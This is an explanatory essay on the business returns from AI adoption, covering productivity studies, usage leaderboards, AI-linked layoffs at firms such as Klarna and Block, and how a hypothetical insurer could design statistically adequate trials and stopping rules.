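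MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

A bottleneck could explain most of the difference between the increase in code and the increase in releases. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work needed for a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the time for each release falls to 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77 of what it was. The team can then produce about 30% more releases. To produce many more, it would have to speed up the other 64% of the work.

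The two studies are compatible, since He and colleagues counted proposed changes and Demirer, Musolff and Yang also counted finished products. Finished products are a better guide to a company's return, but even a release earns nothing by itself, and download figures suggest that some of the additional software found few users. An insurer could make the mistake of counting the letters its AI assistant drafts instead of the claims its handlers settle.

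### How much do stronger models change?

Nearly all of this evidence is about AI that companies could buy in 2025 or early 2026, and developers have since replaced those models with much stronger ones. Korst and Puntoni finished their survey in July 2025, and the executives who answered Yotzov and colleagues in January 2026 were looking back as far as early 2023. These results reflect older AI and probably underestimate what a company could achieve with AI bought in December 2026.

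Chatterji and colleagues found that AI use accelerated in early 2026 among organisations that had joined at quite different times. If each had been learning only from its own experience, the acceleration should have come at different times too. A more likely cause is something that affected them all at once, such as better models.

Better models address some obstacles to using AI more than others. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the main reasons companies gave for not investing in AI were immature technology, uncertain capabilities, untrained staff and concerns about privacy. Better models directly address the immaturity of the technology and, once companies have tested them, the uncertainty about what it can do. Staff may need less training to use them, but companies still have to decide which customer records the models can access. Likewise, when MIT NANDA asked why pilots stalled,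 resistance to new tools ranked first and doubts about the quality of models ranked second.

A stronger model can create more work for the slower stages of the process. If it writes code five times as fast instead of 2.8 times, the team in the earlier example produces 40% more releases than it did without AI, up from 30%. The additional gain is small unless AI also helps with reviewing and testing, which newer models may well do. The company would still need evidence that customers wanted the extra software.

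Better technology also doesn't repay money a company has already spent. If Marlow bought a three-year licence in 2024 for a system that misread its files, a different system's success in 2026 doesn't make the first purchase a good one. At most, the first project may have made the second easier.

Research takes months to carry out and publish, so as long as AI keeps improving quickly, every study will describe models that companies have since replaced. Anyone who dismisses studies for that reason will never find one that counts against AI, and would also have to dismiss the favourable ones, including the one that found a 37% saving in writing time.

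Executives' forecasts can help test whether weak models explain the low returns so far, because they cover the better models as well as the old ones. Executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the three years to about the end of 2028, nearly five times the gain they reported for the previous three. The researchers plan to repeat the survey twice a year. The gain may not arrive evenly, but if executives in late 2027 still report only about 0.1% a year, as they did before, weak models will be a much less convincing explanation. In Wang's study, companies that bought earlier fashionable technologies had higher returns by the third year, and by late 2027 many users of generative AI will have had it for more than three years.

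## How does pressure to adopt change the way AI is deployed?

Half of the chief executives in BCG's survey thought their jobs depended on getting AI right, yet few companies can point to a large return. In the meantime, executives can show activity by announcing a programme, counting how many employees use AI, or cutting the jobs they expect it to take over. All three affect how employees below them use the technology.

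### Adoption in name only

Meyer and Rowan's 1977 theory explains why organisations adopt practices to win approval. When a practice doesn't suit the work, an organisation can adopt it formally and let its staff carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. For example, a hospital's quality committee might meet every month while the doctors and nurses ignore its minutes. This can be sensible if complying with the outside demand would have made the hospital worse.

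Zbaracki (1998), in *The rhetoric and reality of total quality management*, showed how what organisations say about a method can come to differ from what they do, without anyone planning it. He used documents, observation and interviews to study quality programmes in five organisations. Managers heard success stories from elsewhere and used them to design their own programmes. They then selectively passed on their own successes, which made public discussion of the method too optimistic.

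According to AcaWiki's *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management*, Zbaracki distinguished a technical version of the method, which relied partly on statistics, from a rhetorical one. Some people didn't know what the technical version involved, and others found the statistics intimidating. An organisation could therefore keep using the method's vocabulary without most of its practices. Kolesar had already complained that many American companies practised only "partial quality management".

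The same filtering could easily happen with AI. Suppose ten teams at Marlow Mutual try the assistant. Three save time, five notice no difference and two lose time. Only the three successful teams offer to present their results to the board, and the chief executive then tells a conference that teams across Marlow are saving time. An executive in the audience will wrongly conclude that the assistant helped most of the teams, even though nobody lied.

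A survey by Great Place to Work found the kind of gap that decoupling would produce (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*). Great Place to Work asked nearly 4,000 workers in 25 countries whether their company provided AI tools that helped them do their job better. The share who said yes was 82% among executives, 48% among frontline managers and 38% among staff who managed nobody. But the question combines having a tool with finding it useful. A claims handler whose assistant slows them down might answer no despite having the tool, and executives may do more of the writing and summarising that AI does well.

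### Targets for using AI

A company that suspects its staff are ignoring AI may start measuring how much they use it. Several large technology companies have counted *tokens*, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers. Fortune (2026) reports that the leaderboard recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days.

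That is about 700 million tokens per worker, far more than anyone could read or type in a month. Most presumably came from software agents repeatedly sending the same code and documents to a model. An engineer whose agent is stuck in a loop could therefore score about as high as one whose agent is solving a hard problem.

Amazon had a leaderboard too, and some employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to move up it, according to Allwork.Space's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ Is Turning AI Adoption Into A Dangerously Flawed Corporate Scoreboard* (2026). Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers looked at the numbers anyway. Both companies soon dropped the tracking, and Fortune quotes an Amazon senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, asking staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget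 in four months.

An anonymous employee at Salesforce, which has a similar leaderboard, told 404 Media that staff expected AI use to count towards their performance ratings, if it didn't already. This is one person's impression of company policy, but people can change their behaviour because of a rule they only suspect exists.

Economists and managers call this problem Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. It can happen even if nobody cheats. Suppose a Marlow handler writes 100 letters a month. The assistant saves ten minutes on each of the 40 long letters but wastes two minutes on each of the 60 short ones. If the handler can choose when to use it, they use it only for the long letters and save 400 minutes. If Marlow requires it for 90% of letters, the handler must also use it for 50 short ones, which more than doubles use but cuts the time saved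 by a quarter, to 300 minutes.

Before the target, handlers used the assistant where it helped, so Marlow could have learned something from usage figures. Afterwards, the figures mostly showed that handlers were complying with the target.

IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* describes the leaderboards as a way to get employees to search for valuable new uses of AI, and one good discovery could pay for many wasted tokens. But this works only if employees share what they find. Researchers at DORA, a research programme on software development, have heard of developers keeping their best prompts and methods to themselves to beat their colleagues.

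### Too busy to learn

Managers can also raise their demands for output because staff now have AI. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, found that these demands may leave people without time to learn how to use AI. They interviewed 27 pairs of developers at a large software company. Both members of a pair had the same manager, seniority and main programming language, but one used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot much more than the other. Over about two months, the typical frequent user used it on 33 days and the typical infrequent user on five or six.

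Many of the developers said management expected them to work faster because they had the tool. Tighter deadlines left them less time to experiment, so they went back to methods they already knew. One developer called it a "chicken or egg problem", since becoming more productive first took time that nobody had. Miller and colleagues named this the *Productivity Pressure Paradox*.

Suppose a developer needs 40 hours of practice before the tool saves four hours a week. Once trained, the developer recovers those 40 hours in ten weeks. But if the manager adds four hours of work a week from the first day, the developer may never find the time to practice, and would then conclude that the tool doesn't help.

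The study's clever matching does little to support this finding. Because both members of a pair worked for the same manager, pressure from that manager can't by itself explain why one used Copilot more. The evidence for the paradox comes from developers' accounts of their own work, and the researchers caution that their design can't establish causes. They also measured only Copilot use, so a developer who preferred another AI tool would have looked like an infrequent user. Five of the nine researchers worked for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and may have a commercial interest in the conclusion that disappointed customers need more training.

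But the developers were specific about what had helped. Members of one team praised a colleague who had shared a screen and built a type of component the team made all the time. Another developer said that some weeks ten or more general training sessions appeared in the calendar, so many that it was tempting to attend none.

### Cutting jobs before AI can do them

Thomas Davenport, the reengineering pioneer, and Laks Srinivasan found that 60% of organisations had cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do, according to HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*. They describe these cuts as thirty times as common as cuts resulting from AI already in use. If both figures count organisations, only about 2% had cut jobs because of AI already in use.

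Other surveys suggest that far fewer companies are cutting jobs over AI. In an October 2025 Goldman Sachs survey, bankers reported that only 11% of their corporate clients were linking layoffs to AI, though the share was 31% in technology, media and communications (Fortune, 2025). More than 90% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment.

The wording may explain part of the difference. An executive who cut jobs to prepare for AI could truthfully say that AI had changed nothing yet. The companies probably differed as well. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 90% of organisations reported moderate or great value from AI. They were hardly typical, so I would not apply the 60% figure to companies in general.

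Employers also have a reason to blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway, which is a form of AI washing. Citing a modern strategy sounds better than citing weak sales.

Whatever the true number, the cuts don't seem to produce the returns. Angelo also reports a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Of the companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% had reduced their workforce, but those with high returns had done so about as often as those with low or negative returns. If job cuts were the main way to profit from AI, the companies with high returns should have made them more often.

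Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, goes further and calls such layoffs self-defeating. Ma and colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Comments about AI became sharply more negative after a company announced AI-related layoffs, and companies whose staff felt better about AI tended to be more productive. The layoffs may well have caused the more negative comments. The link between staff attitudes and productivity is harder to interpret, because people at a thriving company have less to fear from AI.

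Many companies that cut jobs because of AI later refill some of them. In a survey by Orgvue, 32% of organisations that had cut staff because of AI's promised savings had since rehired, according to TechIntelPro's *Orgvue Research* (2026). In a Careerminds poll of 600 HR professionals, reported in HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*, about 68% of organisations that had made AI-led layoffs had refilled at least a quarter of the jobs. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software and Careerminds sells services for companies making layoffs, so both gain if employers worry about handling layoffs badly.

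A company that rehires for some of the jobs it cut may still have saved money. If it cuts 100 jobs and refills 30, it has 70 fewer salaries to pay. To know whether it came out ahead, it would have to compare that saving with the cost of severance, recruitment and any problems between the cuts and the rehiring.

### Klarna and Block

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is often cited as the company that replaced people with AI and regretted it. In 2024 it said its customer service assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, and it expected profit to improve by $40 million that year as a result. In 2025 it started recruiting human agents again. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* called this a sharp reversal.

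Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, disputes that. He told OODA Loop that the assistant was still handling 1.3 million errands a month, the work of about 800 people, and that the new agents would take the more demanding conversations. He also said on a podcast that Klarna had focused too much on cost, CX Dive reports. Klarna seems to have kept the assistant for simple questions, such as whether a payment has arrived, but changed its mind about using it for the rest.

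The original 700 agents worked for outside contractors, and Siemiatkowski says they moved to other work. Klarna's own workforce shrank from about 7,000 in 2022 to 3,000, mainly because it did not replace the roughly 20% of employees who left each year. At that rate, the decline would take nearly four years. Klarna froze most hiring only in December 2023 and launched the assistant early the next year, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

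The American payments company Block made a faster and larger cut, of more than 40% of its staff, early in 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, says the company now develops and ships products faster, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026). In the third quarter, gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier while spending on product development fell 11%, to $636 million.

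The savings have held so far, but the restructuring cost about $495 million, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Development spending has fallen by roughly $79 million a quarter. At that rate, it would take more than six quarters to cover the restructuring cost, though savings in other departments would shorten that time.

Block's profit doesn't show what AI contributed either. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the growth in adjusted operating income almost entirely to consumer lending, and Block might have made those loans with its old workforce. Dorsey has also begun selling Block's internal AI tools to other companies, which are more likely to buy them if they believe AI made the smaller workforce possible.

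### Do rushed companies check less?

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that an AI voice bot would replace 45 customer service jobs, but within weeks it found that this was a mistake. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*, but staff reported rising workloads. Their union said managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

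The union took the bank to the workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

Simple arithmetic might have raised doubts earlier. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 for each of the 45 jobs, or about nine per working day. Nine calls don't fill a day unless they are very long. The bank may have had other reasons to think it could manage without these people, but it has not published the assessment.

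Nothing in the bank's statement shows that anyone rushed, so haste may not have been the cause. The union thought the bank was using AI as cover for cutting costs, in which case more time would have changed nothing. Or the bank may have measured the bot correctly but failed to forecast how many customers would call, which a slower assessment could have missed just as easily.

The bank now appears to be planning in more detail. Neely (2026) reports in *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task* that the bank has divided every role into tasks and skills, as part of a programme costing about $90 million over three years. This breakdown should make it easier to see which parts of a job a bot would leave undone.

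Surveys suggest that weak checks are common. Faisal Hoque's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* reports that nearly a quarter of HR leaders admitted to deciding on layoffs without first testing the business case. Allwork.Space (2026) reports that more than a third of leaders had no formal plan for governing AI agents, and a similar share doubted they could quickly shut down a system that was causing harm. These answers don't show why checks are weak. A company may lack people with the right skills, assume that its supplier has dealt with security, or use agents only where they can do little damage.

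The best evidence that pressure does not lower quality comes from the 802 developers ordered to double their output. The share of their changes that the company reversed did not rise. But a company reverses a change only after somebody notices a fault, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. DORA warns that developers under pressure to produce more may accept poor AI-written code without reviewing it properly. This warning is plausible, but it is not a measurement.

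To isolate the effect of haste, a company could give similar teams the same tools and budget and randomly assign some of them a tight deadline. Outside reviewers could then count each team's untested features and the AI agents that have more access than their tasks require.

A deadline could do the most harm by leading a company to give an AI agent too much access. Suppose a company wants an agent to prepare claim payments. Building an account that lets the agent prepare payments but not send them would take three more weeks, and the delay would cost $60,000. Without that limit, there is a 2% chance that the agent sends $5 million to the wrong people, an expected loss of $100,000, so the company should wait. But a project manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to launch without the limit, because waiting means a $60,000 cost and a missed deadline, while the $5 million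 loss will probably never happen and may be someone else's problem if it does.

If the chance of the error were 1%, the expected loss would be $50,000 and the delay would cost more than it saved. Marlow might still pay for the delay to avoid risking a much larger loss. Skipping a safeguard is sometimes reasonable, but whoever would answer for the error should make that decision.

### Why failing projects continue

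Pressure can also keep a project going after it has produced poor results. In 1976, Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some students made the first decision themselves, while others inherited it. When the chosen part did badly, those who had chosen it gave it more money in the next round than those who had inherited the choice. Researchers call this *escalation of commitment*, and Staw explained it as an attempt to justify the earlier decision.

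Continuing after a loss isn't always escalation. On the most careful count, Marlow's assistant lost $200,000 in its first year, but Marlow won't have to pay the setup costs again. In the second year the assistant should bring in $600,000 and cost $400,000, so Marlow should keep it. If handlers lose patience with the drafts and it brings in only $300,000, Marlow should stop using it. The $800,000 already spent is gone either way. A new claims director would probably accept this more easily than the one who bought the assistant, who may object that stopping would waste the money.

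AI makes escalation harder to recognise because the next model might fix the problem. One way to tell is to ask the executive in charge what the next model would have to do to fix it, and whether they would buy the system today if someone else had proposed it.

Companies do give up on many AI projects. Meta and Amazon abandoned their leaderboards quickly, and Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects. People Matters reports that more than half of HR leaders in the Careerminds survey said their organisations had refilled jobs within six months of cutting them.

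But a count of abandoned projects can hide escalation in the expensive ones. Suppose a company has 90 small AI projects costing $50,000 each and ten large ones costing $5 million each. It stops 60 of the small ones and none of the large ones. It has abandoned 60% of its projects, but those projects account for less than 6% of the total cost. Executives are also more likely to have publicly backed the large ones.

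### When a push from above helps

Without pressure, many people would ignore a useful tool. One developer in Miller and colleagues' study had given up on Copilot but decided to try again after a month of encouragement from management. Another, whose leaders had not pushed Copilot, said the team hadn't done much with it. Great Place to Work found that at typical workplaces only 15% of employees were enthusiastic about change, and another 35% were open to it.

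Companies also have an economic reason to push employees to use AI. Suppose a Marlow handler would need ten hours to work out how to use the assistant on flood claims, and that doing so would save the handler eight hours a year and 20 colleagues five hours each. The effort is worthwhile for Marlow, but a handler who gets no credit for helping colleagues loses two hours in the first year. Marlow can solve this by giving the handler the ten hours and asking for a demonstration at the end, but not by setting a target for weekly logins.

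Slow deployment can weaken safeguards too. MIT NANDA found that employees at most companies already use personal AI tools for work. If Marlow's security team takes nine months to approve an assistant, some handlers will paste customers' medical reports into their own accounts while they wait, and Marlow cannot limit what the tool does there or see its mistakes. Marlow could reduce that risk by quickly approving one assistant for files without personal details while the team finishes reviewing the rest.

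## How can a company test a technology before committing to it?

Marlow Mutual can't learn from its rivals whether its own files and staff are ready for an AI assistant. Swanson and Ramiller (2004) called decisions that start from such questions *mindful innovation*. As Fichman (2004) explains in *Going Beyond the Dominant Paradigm for Information Technology Innovation Research*, a mindful company uses facts about its own situation to decide whether and when to adopt a technology and how to use it. It may still buy what its rivals bought.

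The evidence that mindfulness improves results is suggestive but mostly weak. Wolf, Beck and Pahlke (2012), in *Mindfully Resisting the Bandwagon*, surveyed 302 senior IT managers at financial companies in the US, Canada and the UK about technology decisions during the 2007–2009 financial crisis. The more mindful companies reported getting more value from their technology, and market turmoil did less to push their top managers into imitating others. But the same managers rated both their company's mindfulness and its results, so those who were proud of their company may have rated both highly. In a shorter account with the same title, Beck, König and colleagues call the finding about value "first evidence". *Top Management Support, Collective Mindfulness, and Information Systems Performance* (2013) reports a survey of 47 chief executives in which only one of five aspects of mindfulness, attention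 to how systems were running, predicted performance.

*How Posture-Profile Misalignment in IT Innovation Diminishes Returns* (Fichman and Melville, 2014) examined productivity at more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants. Adopting new networking technology was associated with much smaller productivity gains at companies whose eagerness to lead didn't match their resources for innovation. This supports the idea that the same technology can be worth more to one company than to another, though the study didn't measure mindfulness.

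An experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups comes closer to a direct test. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) showed some of the start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, which prompted them to look for uses across more of their business. These start-ups found 44% more uses than the others and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The largest revenue gains were in the top tenth of companies, so a typical start-up may have gained much less. An insurer with 500 claims handlers also can't rearrange its work as quickly as a start-up.

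### How large does a trial have to be?

Suppose Marlow gives the assistant to a random half of its claims teams and then compares the two halves. Teams differ for many reasons besides AI, and the standard deviation of their output is 20% of the average. Marlow wants no more than a 5% chance of seeing an effect that isn't there (the *significance level*) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the *power*). The number of teams it needs in each group is

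n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the gain Marlow wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 is how far from zero an estimate must be to count as significant, measured in standard errors (the typical size of a chance error in the estimate). The 0.84 adds enough margin for a real gain to pass that test 80% of the time. The 2 appears because chance affects the averages of both groups.

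Marlow would need about 250 teams in each group to detect a 5% gain. The number of teams needed quadruples each time the gain to be detected halves, so Marlow would need about 3,200 in each group to detect a gain of 1.4%, the average that executives in four countries expected from AI over three years.

Marlow's 500 handlers work in 50 teams of ten, which allows only 25 teams in each group. With so few teams, Marlow could reliably detect only a gain of about 16% or more. If the true gain were 5%, it would still have about a one in seven chance of finding a significant improvement by luck, but the estimate would have to be at least 11% to be significant. A company that publicised such a result would therefore be advertising more than twice the real gain, even if its calculations were correct.

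Marlow can run the trial with far fewer teams if it measures each team's output beforehand as well as afterwards. If fast teams tend to stay fast, their earlier output explains much of the difference between them after the trial. Using one earlier measurement multiplies the number of teams needed by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between a team's output before and after. With a correlation of 0.8, Marlow needs 64% fewer teams.

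If output is erratic, earlier measurements help less, and averaging several later ones works better. *Beyond baseline and follow-up* (McKenzie, 2012) recommends this for volatile outcomes such as business profits. The table shows roughly how many teams each group needs to detect a 5% gain.

| Measurements of each team | Steady output (correlation 0.8) | Erratic output (correlation 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
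| One after | 250 | 250 |
| One before, one after | 90 | 230 |
| Four after | 210 | 120 |
| Four before, four after | 25 | 70 |

Marlow's 50 teams are just enough with steady output and eight measurements. These figures assume that the correlation doesn't fade with time, but it usually fades. Even under these favourable conditions, detecting a 1.4% gain would take about 310 teams in each group.

Larger companies have the same difficulty when they measure sales. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 advertising experiments by large American companies, most of which reached millions of customers. The typical margin of error on the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. According to a World Bank blog post about an earlier version of the paper, only three of the 25 could distinguish a 0% return from a 50% return.

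Many companies can't measure the gains they expect from AI on their own, but they can see what their competitors have bought, so they copy those purchases. The same uncertainty can also keep a company from ever adopting a technology that works.

### A trial at Alibaba

Some companies have enough staff for a precise trial. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, involving 5,940 customer service agents who had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. The agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The researchers also had records from the four weeks before the trial.

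| Outcome | Effect of having the assistant |
|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% |
| Length of the whole chat | −1.1% |
| Customer rating, out of five | +0.04 points |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No significant change |

The effect was largest on the step the assistant was designed for. The average chat lasted nearly eight minutes, so a 1.1% reduction saved about five seconds. Agents often handled several chats at once, so this may not have saved them five seconds of work. Customers were slightly happier, but no less likely to come back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant didn't give agents any new powers to solve problems.

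These are the effects of giving agents the assistant, whether or not they used it, which is the right measure for a company deciding whether to offer a tool. Agents used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, and Ni and colleagues estimate that the effects of using it were about four times as large.

They also found that the agents with the lowest earlier ratings gained 0.81 points, while those with the highest lost 0.28. They suggest that the best agents began switching between customers more and kept each one waiting longer. But this breakdown is less trustworthy than the averages across all agents, because very high and very low ratings are partly luck and tend to drift back toward the average anyway. The lowest-rated agents with the assistant improved by 0.80 points in total, so the 0.81 estimate counts all of that improvement as the assistant's effect, including any recovery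 they would have made without it.

Two of the six researchers work for Alibaba. The company gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended, which left little time to consider whether the best agents should have it.

### Making a rollout informative

Few companies have 6,000 agents to experiment on, but most introduce new software in stages because they can't train everyone at once. If Marlow chose at random which teams got the software first, the teams still waiting would serve as a comparison group at almost no extra cost. At the company that ordered 802 developers to double their output, the developers instead chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of AI's effect is uncertain, as *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* acknowledges.

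The stages of a rollout must be far enough apart to measure the technology's effect. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot at three companies. One of them, an electronics manufacturer, invited 3,054 developers to use it in random order, but all of them had access within about six weeks. The estimated effect was a 54% increase in completed tasks, but the margin of error ran from a 30% fall to a 138% rise.

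Combining results from several companies helps because one company's trial may not produce a statistically significant result. Of the three companies, only Microsoft's result was significant on its own. Across all three, with 4,867 developers, Copilot increased completed tasks by 26%, though the margin of error was still wide, from 6% to 46%. Microsoft's trial also ended early because developers without Copilot wanted it, and another trial at the consultancy Accenture largely failed when layoffs hit 42% of the participants.

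A shortage of licences can make random assignment easier to accept. When Microsoft limited each customer to 300 licences for its office assistant, 66 companies agreed to allocate at least 50 of them by lot. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that workers offered a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email but no less time in meetings. The study didn't establish whether they got more done, and Microsoft, which ran it, sells the assistant.

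Insurers could also pool their results. With steady output and eight measurements per team, 13 insurers of Marlow's size could together detect a gain of 1.4%. They would have to measure output the same way. They would also have to agree to share their results before seeing them, or failures would be left out, as they are from collections of success stories. Rivals may not want to help one another, but a trade association could collect the figures without revealing which insurer they came from.

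Even pooled trials would miss some effects. Comparing teams within a company doesn't show what happens when the whole company reorganises or its competitors respond. According to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), experiments that assign whole companies are generally infeasible, though the start-up study was one.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A trial or pilot is useful only if somebody acts on the result. Escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project, can prevent that. Fichman notes that it is more likely when a project's managers know more about its progress than others do. Before the trial, the company can write a stopping rule that specifies the measure, the result that would end the project, who will decide and when.

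The rule doesn't have to demand statistical significance. Suppose that keeping the assistant costs Marlow $400,000 a year and each 1% of extra output is worth $200,000, so it breaks even at a gain of 2%. Marlow runs its best trial, with steady output, 25 teams in each group and eight measurements per team:

| Rule | Keeps an assistant with a 5% gain | Keeps a useless assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it if the gain is statistically significant | 81% of the time | 2.5% of the time |
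| Keep it if the estimated gain exceeds 2% | 96% of the time | 13% of the time |

Researchers have good reason to prefer the first rule, because they don't want to publish false discoveries. Marlow may prefer the second, because keeping a useless assistant for another year would cost it $400,000, while dropping one that produces a 5% gain would mean giving up $600,000.

Setting the date in advance matters as much as setting the threshold. Checking a useless assistant ten times at equal intervals, and announcing success or failure as soon as a difference looks significant, raises the chance of a false result from 5% to about 19%. An impatient sponsor could therefore find a false success without cheating. Marlow should still stop early if the assistant causes serious errors, but the plan should include that rule too.

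### Who should judge the result?

If the claims director's career depends on the assistant's success, somebody else should analyse the trial. The director can help choose a sensible measure beforehand, since an outsider may not know which claims are hard. The finance department, or an outside researcher paid the same whatever the result, could then report directly to the board.

One large technology company randomly gave some of its sales and support staff a set of AI tools during 2024 and 2025, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*. The company shares the analysis with researchers at Stanford. They direct the analysis code, the company's statisticians run it, and the researchers receive only the combined results. This keeps individual records private and makes it harder for the company to choose a flattering calculation, but the researchers still depend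 on the company for accurate data. In the Copilot trials, as Demirer stressed to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments themselves, and Demirer and colleagues only analysed the data.

### Keeping the commitment short

A trial cannot recover money that a company has already promised to a supplier. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard warns that committing to one AI provider too early may leave a company stuck with an unsuitable platform within six months to a year.

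Suppose Marlow can renew its $300,000 licence each year or sign for three years at a 20% discount, for a total of $720,000. If Marlow would leave either after the first year or not at all, the longer contract is cheaper on average as long as the chance of leaving is below 30%. For an unproven technology, the chance could easily be higher.

Marlow can also limit its setup losses by keeping its instructions, test cases and records in a form that another supplier's system can use. Otherwise it may keep the assistant simply because leaving is expensive. Fichman thinks high switching costs may explain why companies kept enterprise resource planning systems despite heavy criticism, so long use isn't proof of a good return.

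### Can trials keep up with the models?

By the time a company has results from its own trial, developers may have replaced the model it tested. Published research has the same problem, usually with a longer delay. Alibaba could have read its results within weeks, while Ni and colleagues' paper is dated almost three years after the trial began.

Better models can also make people unwilling to work without them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, had found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. In a second experiment, begun in August 2025, developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers the new figures unreliable, partly because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to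 do them without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks. METR had also cut the developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made them choosier.

METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. One large enterprise scheduled a ten-day experiment with AI agents in February 2026, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*. That may be long enough to compare the quality of finished tasks, but not to find out whether people keep using the agents.

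A company can instead run trials continuously, always on the current version. Whenever a new model arrives, Marlow's software could randomly send half of the letters to it and half to the old one. Nobody would have to work without AI, and handlers couldn't hold letters back, because the software would choose the model only after a letter was needed. If the time spent on a letter has a standard deviation as large as its average, detecting a 2% difference would take about 78,000 letters. Marlow's handlers write 50,000 a month, so the trial would take about seven weeks.

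A test on letters won't show whether the assistant helps settle claims, or what happens to handlers' skills over a year. To find out, Marlow could randomly choose some teams to go without the assistant for longer, while the others always get the latest version. It would then be testing its policy of using AI rather than any one model, so a new release halfway through wouldn't invalidate the trial.
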